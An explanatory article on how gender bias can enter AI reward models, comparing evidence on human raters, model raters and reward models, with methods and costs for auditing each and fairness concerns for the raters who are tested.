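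In a small French study, *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) removed the grammatical signs of gender from the records of 50 male and 50 female hospital patients. They gave occupations in both masculine and feminine forms, such as "infirmier/infirmière" for a nurse. Nine college-aged annotators then guessed each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) through 4 (uncertain) to 7 (male). Five relied on stereotypes, and four favoured neutral answers. Guesses tended towards "male" for manual workers and business owners, and towards "female" for homemakers and lower-level employees. The language models in the study showed similar patterns.

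If a developer picked three of these nine people at random, there would be about a 60% chance that at least two were stereotype users. But the researchers present this part as a proof of concept, and the task asked people to guess. Someone who guesses that a homemaker is a woman will usually be right, and may not let that guess affect how they rate the homemaker's medical summary.

### When model raters and human raters disagree

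Some developers use models as raters, so an auditor may want to know whether a model can replace human raters. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, two models scored the same images as the twelve student volunteers, who came from the researchers' own group. On the 69 images about gender, the models' scores correlated with the volunteers' average at 0.89 and 0.85. The typical difference was about 0.8 points on the scale from 0 to 5, smaller than for any other type of stereotype.

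The models could still misjudge individual pictures badly. One picture showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. The volunteers rated how stereotypical it was at 0.42 on average, while both models rated it 4. The researchers think the models treated the trophies as a strongly masculine cue, even though the picture showed a woman. Across all types of stereotype, one model ranked the stereotypical and counter-stereotypical images in the opposite order from the volunteers in 12 of 100 cases, and the other did so in 16.

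A model rater could therefore agree with people on average but misjudge pictures of women in settings that people associate with men, which are among the pictures an auditor cares about most. The auditor should have people check a sample of these pictures.

### Gender effects in reward models

Reward models are easier to test than people, because people can get bored or guess the purpose of a study. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models, 16 of them dedicated reward models, in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. For one test, they used WinoGender, a set of sentences about people in various occupations, to make 240 pairs of sentences that differed only in the gender of the pronoun.

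The direction of the bias varied between models. Skywork-8B gave the male version the higher score in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B gave the female version the higher score in 65%. Among the 16 dedicated reward models, six leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no clear lean. The results also depended on the prompt. Skywork-8B's figure fell from 73% to 61% when the researchers added an instruction to complete the text.

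Their second test, which used StereoSet, gave more consistent results. Each StereoSet item has a short context with a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical continuation. On the 242 gender pairs, 12 of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly favoured the stereotype, and none significantly favoured the counter-stereotype. ArmoRM-8B was almost balanced on WinoGender, at 51% to 49%, but scored the stereotypical continuation higher in about two thirds of StereoSet's gender pairs.

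WinoGender and StereoSet can disagree. If a model scored "he" higher for mechanics and "she" higher for nurses, the two preferences could cancel out in the WinoGender average, but StereoSet would count both as stereotypes. Opposite templates cancel out in a group image in much the same way. An auditor should therefore report results for each occupation as well as the overall average. StereoSet's continuations can also differ in more than gender, and *IMPLICIT-Bench* cites earlier criticism that many of StereoSet's pairs are unclear about which group or attribute they contrast.

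Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested reward models for images, using sets of similar pictures that differed mainly in the person's gender or race. The models tended to score men's faces higher for occupations that mostly employ men, and women's faces higher for occupations that mostly employ women. However, men's faces also scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while women's faces did not score higher in mostly male ones.

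The gaps were smaller when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces, so a test that shows only faces may exaggerate the bias in ordinary images. The researchers acknowledge that some matched pictures differed in details such as earrings and facial hair.

Before these tests, the researchers adjusted generated images to raise their scores from reward models. One of these models, PickScore, was trained on the choices of anonymous web-app users. Adjusting images to score higher on it increased the rate of sexual content by an average of 19% in images of women and 7% in images of men. An auditor who asked raters only to picture an engineer would have been unlikely to discover this.

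### Why a biased model doesn't prove that its raters were biased

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a gender effect that raters' choices can't have set directly. The researchers scored identical replies to prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a man or a woman. On average, the reward model gave a reply about 0.24 points more when the prompt mentioned a man. But raters compare replies to the same prompt. If the reward model adds a constant c to every reply to that prompt, the predicted choice depends on

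(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

so the comparisons contain no information about c. The 0.24 must come from somewhere else, such as the underlying language model or the way the reward model generalises. It also does no harm in GRPO, a training method that compares replies only within a prompt. It could do harm if a developer used the scores to decide which conversations to keep as training data.

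Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which can already have biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They then used the reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while models built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". People often associate achievement with men and relationships with women, so an auditor could easily mistake this difference between models for a difference between groups of raters.

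The gap narrowed during training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons. In these experiments, reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many.

Image models offer similar evidence. Abdel Magid and colleagues raised images' scores on CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures rather than raters' preferences. Afterward, 26% of the images that had shown women were labeled male. CLIP also assigned the labels, so its own defaults may have affected the figure. PickScore and another of the reward models started from CLIP, and could have inherited some of its associations before learning from any human choices.

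The outputs that raters see can also create a bias. Suppose an image generator draws a deformed hand in 20% of its pictures of male surgeons and 30% of its pictures of female ones. Raters who care only about hands will prefer the man in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of pairs and the woman in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. In the other 62%, neither picture has better hands, so the raters choose at random. The man therefore wins 24% + 31% = 55% of the time. A reward model that can't detect deformed hands may learn to score men higher, even though none of the raters cared about gender.

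How a developer combines the ratings changes the size of the bias. If each rater independently favours the man 55% of the time, a majority of three will favour him 57.5% of the time. The reward gap that fits the majority votes is 0.30, compared with 0.20 for the individual choices.

The last stage of training can enlarge it further. In the idealised case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, a reward gap of g multiplies the odds of the favoured output by

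e^(g/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the model too much. Suppose the model originally produced two kinds of reply equally often, and the gap is 0.20. With λ = 1, it will produce the favoured kind 55% of the time, just as often as the raters chose it. With λ = 0.1, it will do so 88% of the time. An auditor who sees an 88/12 split in a chatbot's replies can't infer that its raters had an equally strong preference.

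### What the rater-state framework would test

Even if the ratings are the source of a bias, working conditions may have shaped those ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. People often associate warmth with women, so a change caused by strain could look like a gender-coded preference, although their hypothesis isn't about gender.

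The most direct test would check whether this preference grows as raters see more distressing material, but it requires records that only developers and contractors have. The researchers have proposed, but not run, a pilot study that would use public models instead. It would collect five replies to each of 200 prompts from three versions of the model Tulu 3 8B from successive stages of training. The researchers would measure features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings, then check whether the measurements are reliable and whether emotional prompts produce different results from neutral ones. They state that even a positive result couldn't show that raters' strain was the cause.

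Their framework is still useful for a gender audit because it shows how a standard check can miss bias. Developers often check a reward model against ratings they held back from training. If those ratings come from the same raters, any bias the raters share will be in both sets, and a model that learned it will still appear accurate.

Some of the preference data for Tulu 3 also came from another model, GPT-4o. A gender bias in such data could pass from model to model without any human rater, so an auditor should first find out who or what made the comparisons.

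### Separating the raters' share

The cleanest way to isolate the raters' contribution would be to have two groups of raters label the same comparisons and train a separate reward model on each set of labels, keeping everything else the same. Any consistent difference between the two models would come from the ratings. But this wouldn't reveal a bias that both groups share. To test for a shared bias, the developer could mix in matched pairs with random labels, so that neither gender wins more often, and check how much of the bias disappears.

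A cheaper check is to give the same matched pairs to the original language model, the reward model and the raters. If the reward model shows a preference and the raters don't, the auditor should look for a cause other than the raters. Models and people often disagree about other features of text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested features such as length, jargon and vagueness, and found that models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

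### What each method costs and explains

At ten seconds per pair, 1,530 judgements of pictures would take a little over four hours of rater time in total. At a minute per pair, the same number of judgements of text would take about 25 hours, close to the combined 28 hours that 50 raters would need to do 1,000 face trials each. The face task also needs judges. Testing a reward model takes no rater time once the pairs exist.

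Matched pairs measure how much a gender cue changes the ratings, which is what a developer most needs to know. They can do this even when raters don't realise they have a preference. But they detect only the effects of the cue the auditor chose, and don't explain them. If raters choose a man in scrubs 55% of the time, they may picture surgeons as men, assume the prompt's writer expected a man, or prefer his facial expression.

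Classification images can suggest which visual cues to test. Suppose a group image of a competent engineer has a heavy jaw and an unsmiling mouth. The auditor could make four versions of a picture, showing a man and a woman, each smiling and not smiling. If raters favour the unsmiling versions equally for both, and otherwise treat the man and woman alike, their ratings depend on expression rather than gender. If they penalise a smile only when the engineer is a woman, they are applying a gendered standard that a simple swap of man for woman could miss.

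The auditor should use different raters for the face task and the matched pairs, so that picturing engineers doesn't affect the ratings. Testing more cues raises the chance of a false alarm, so the threshold has to be stricter. With three cues, detecting a 55/45 preference would take about 1,050 independent judgements per cue. A classification image is most useful if it helps the auditor choose three promising cues from dozens of possible ones. It is much less useful for written replies, where the auditor would do better to vary named features of the text.

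### Fairness to the raters tested

Both methods could harm raters if a contractor used the results to decide whom to keep. Twenty matched pairs are weak evidence about one person. A rater with no preference would choose the man at least 15 times out of 20 in about 2% of tests, and one who tends to choose the man 55% of the time would do so in about 6%. Among 77 raters with no gender preference, one or two would probably reach 15 by chance.

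A classification image may be more damaging because it looks like a picture of what someone thinks. A manager who sees a heavy-jawed "engineer" with an employee's name under it may not ask about the infoVal or the base face, so the auditor should avoid giving the employer individual images or scores. Results for small groups can also identify people, for example when a team has only one woman.

Consent is harder to arrange for paid raters than for volunteers. The students who scored images for *IMPLICIT-Bench* knew beforehand that some of the content might be sensitive, and could stop at any time. The researchers collected no personal data, but no ethics committee reviewed the study. A contractor's employee, however, may feel unable to refuse, and explaining the exact purpose beforehand could change the ratings. One compromise is to tell raters at the start that some of their tasks are for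 research and that the results can't affect their pay or employment, then explain the purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

The developer is also responsible for the guidelines, deadlines and choice of outputs, any of which could contribute to a biased rating. Testing the reward model first avoids exposing individual raters, and may reveal a problem that the developer can fix without testing them. This can't replace a test of raters whose scores are used only for evaluations, because the reward model isn't trained on those scores.
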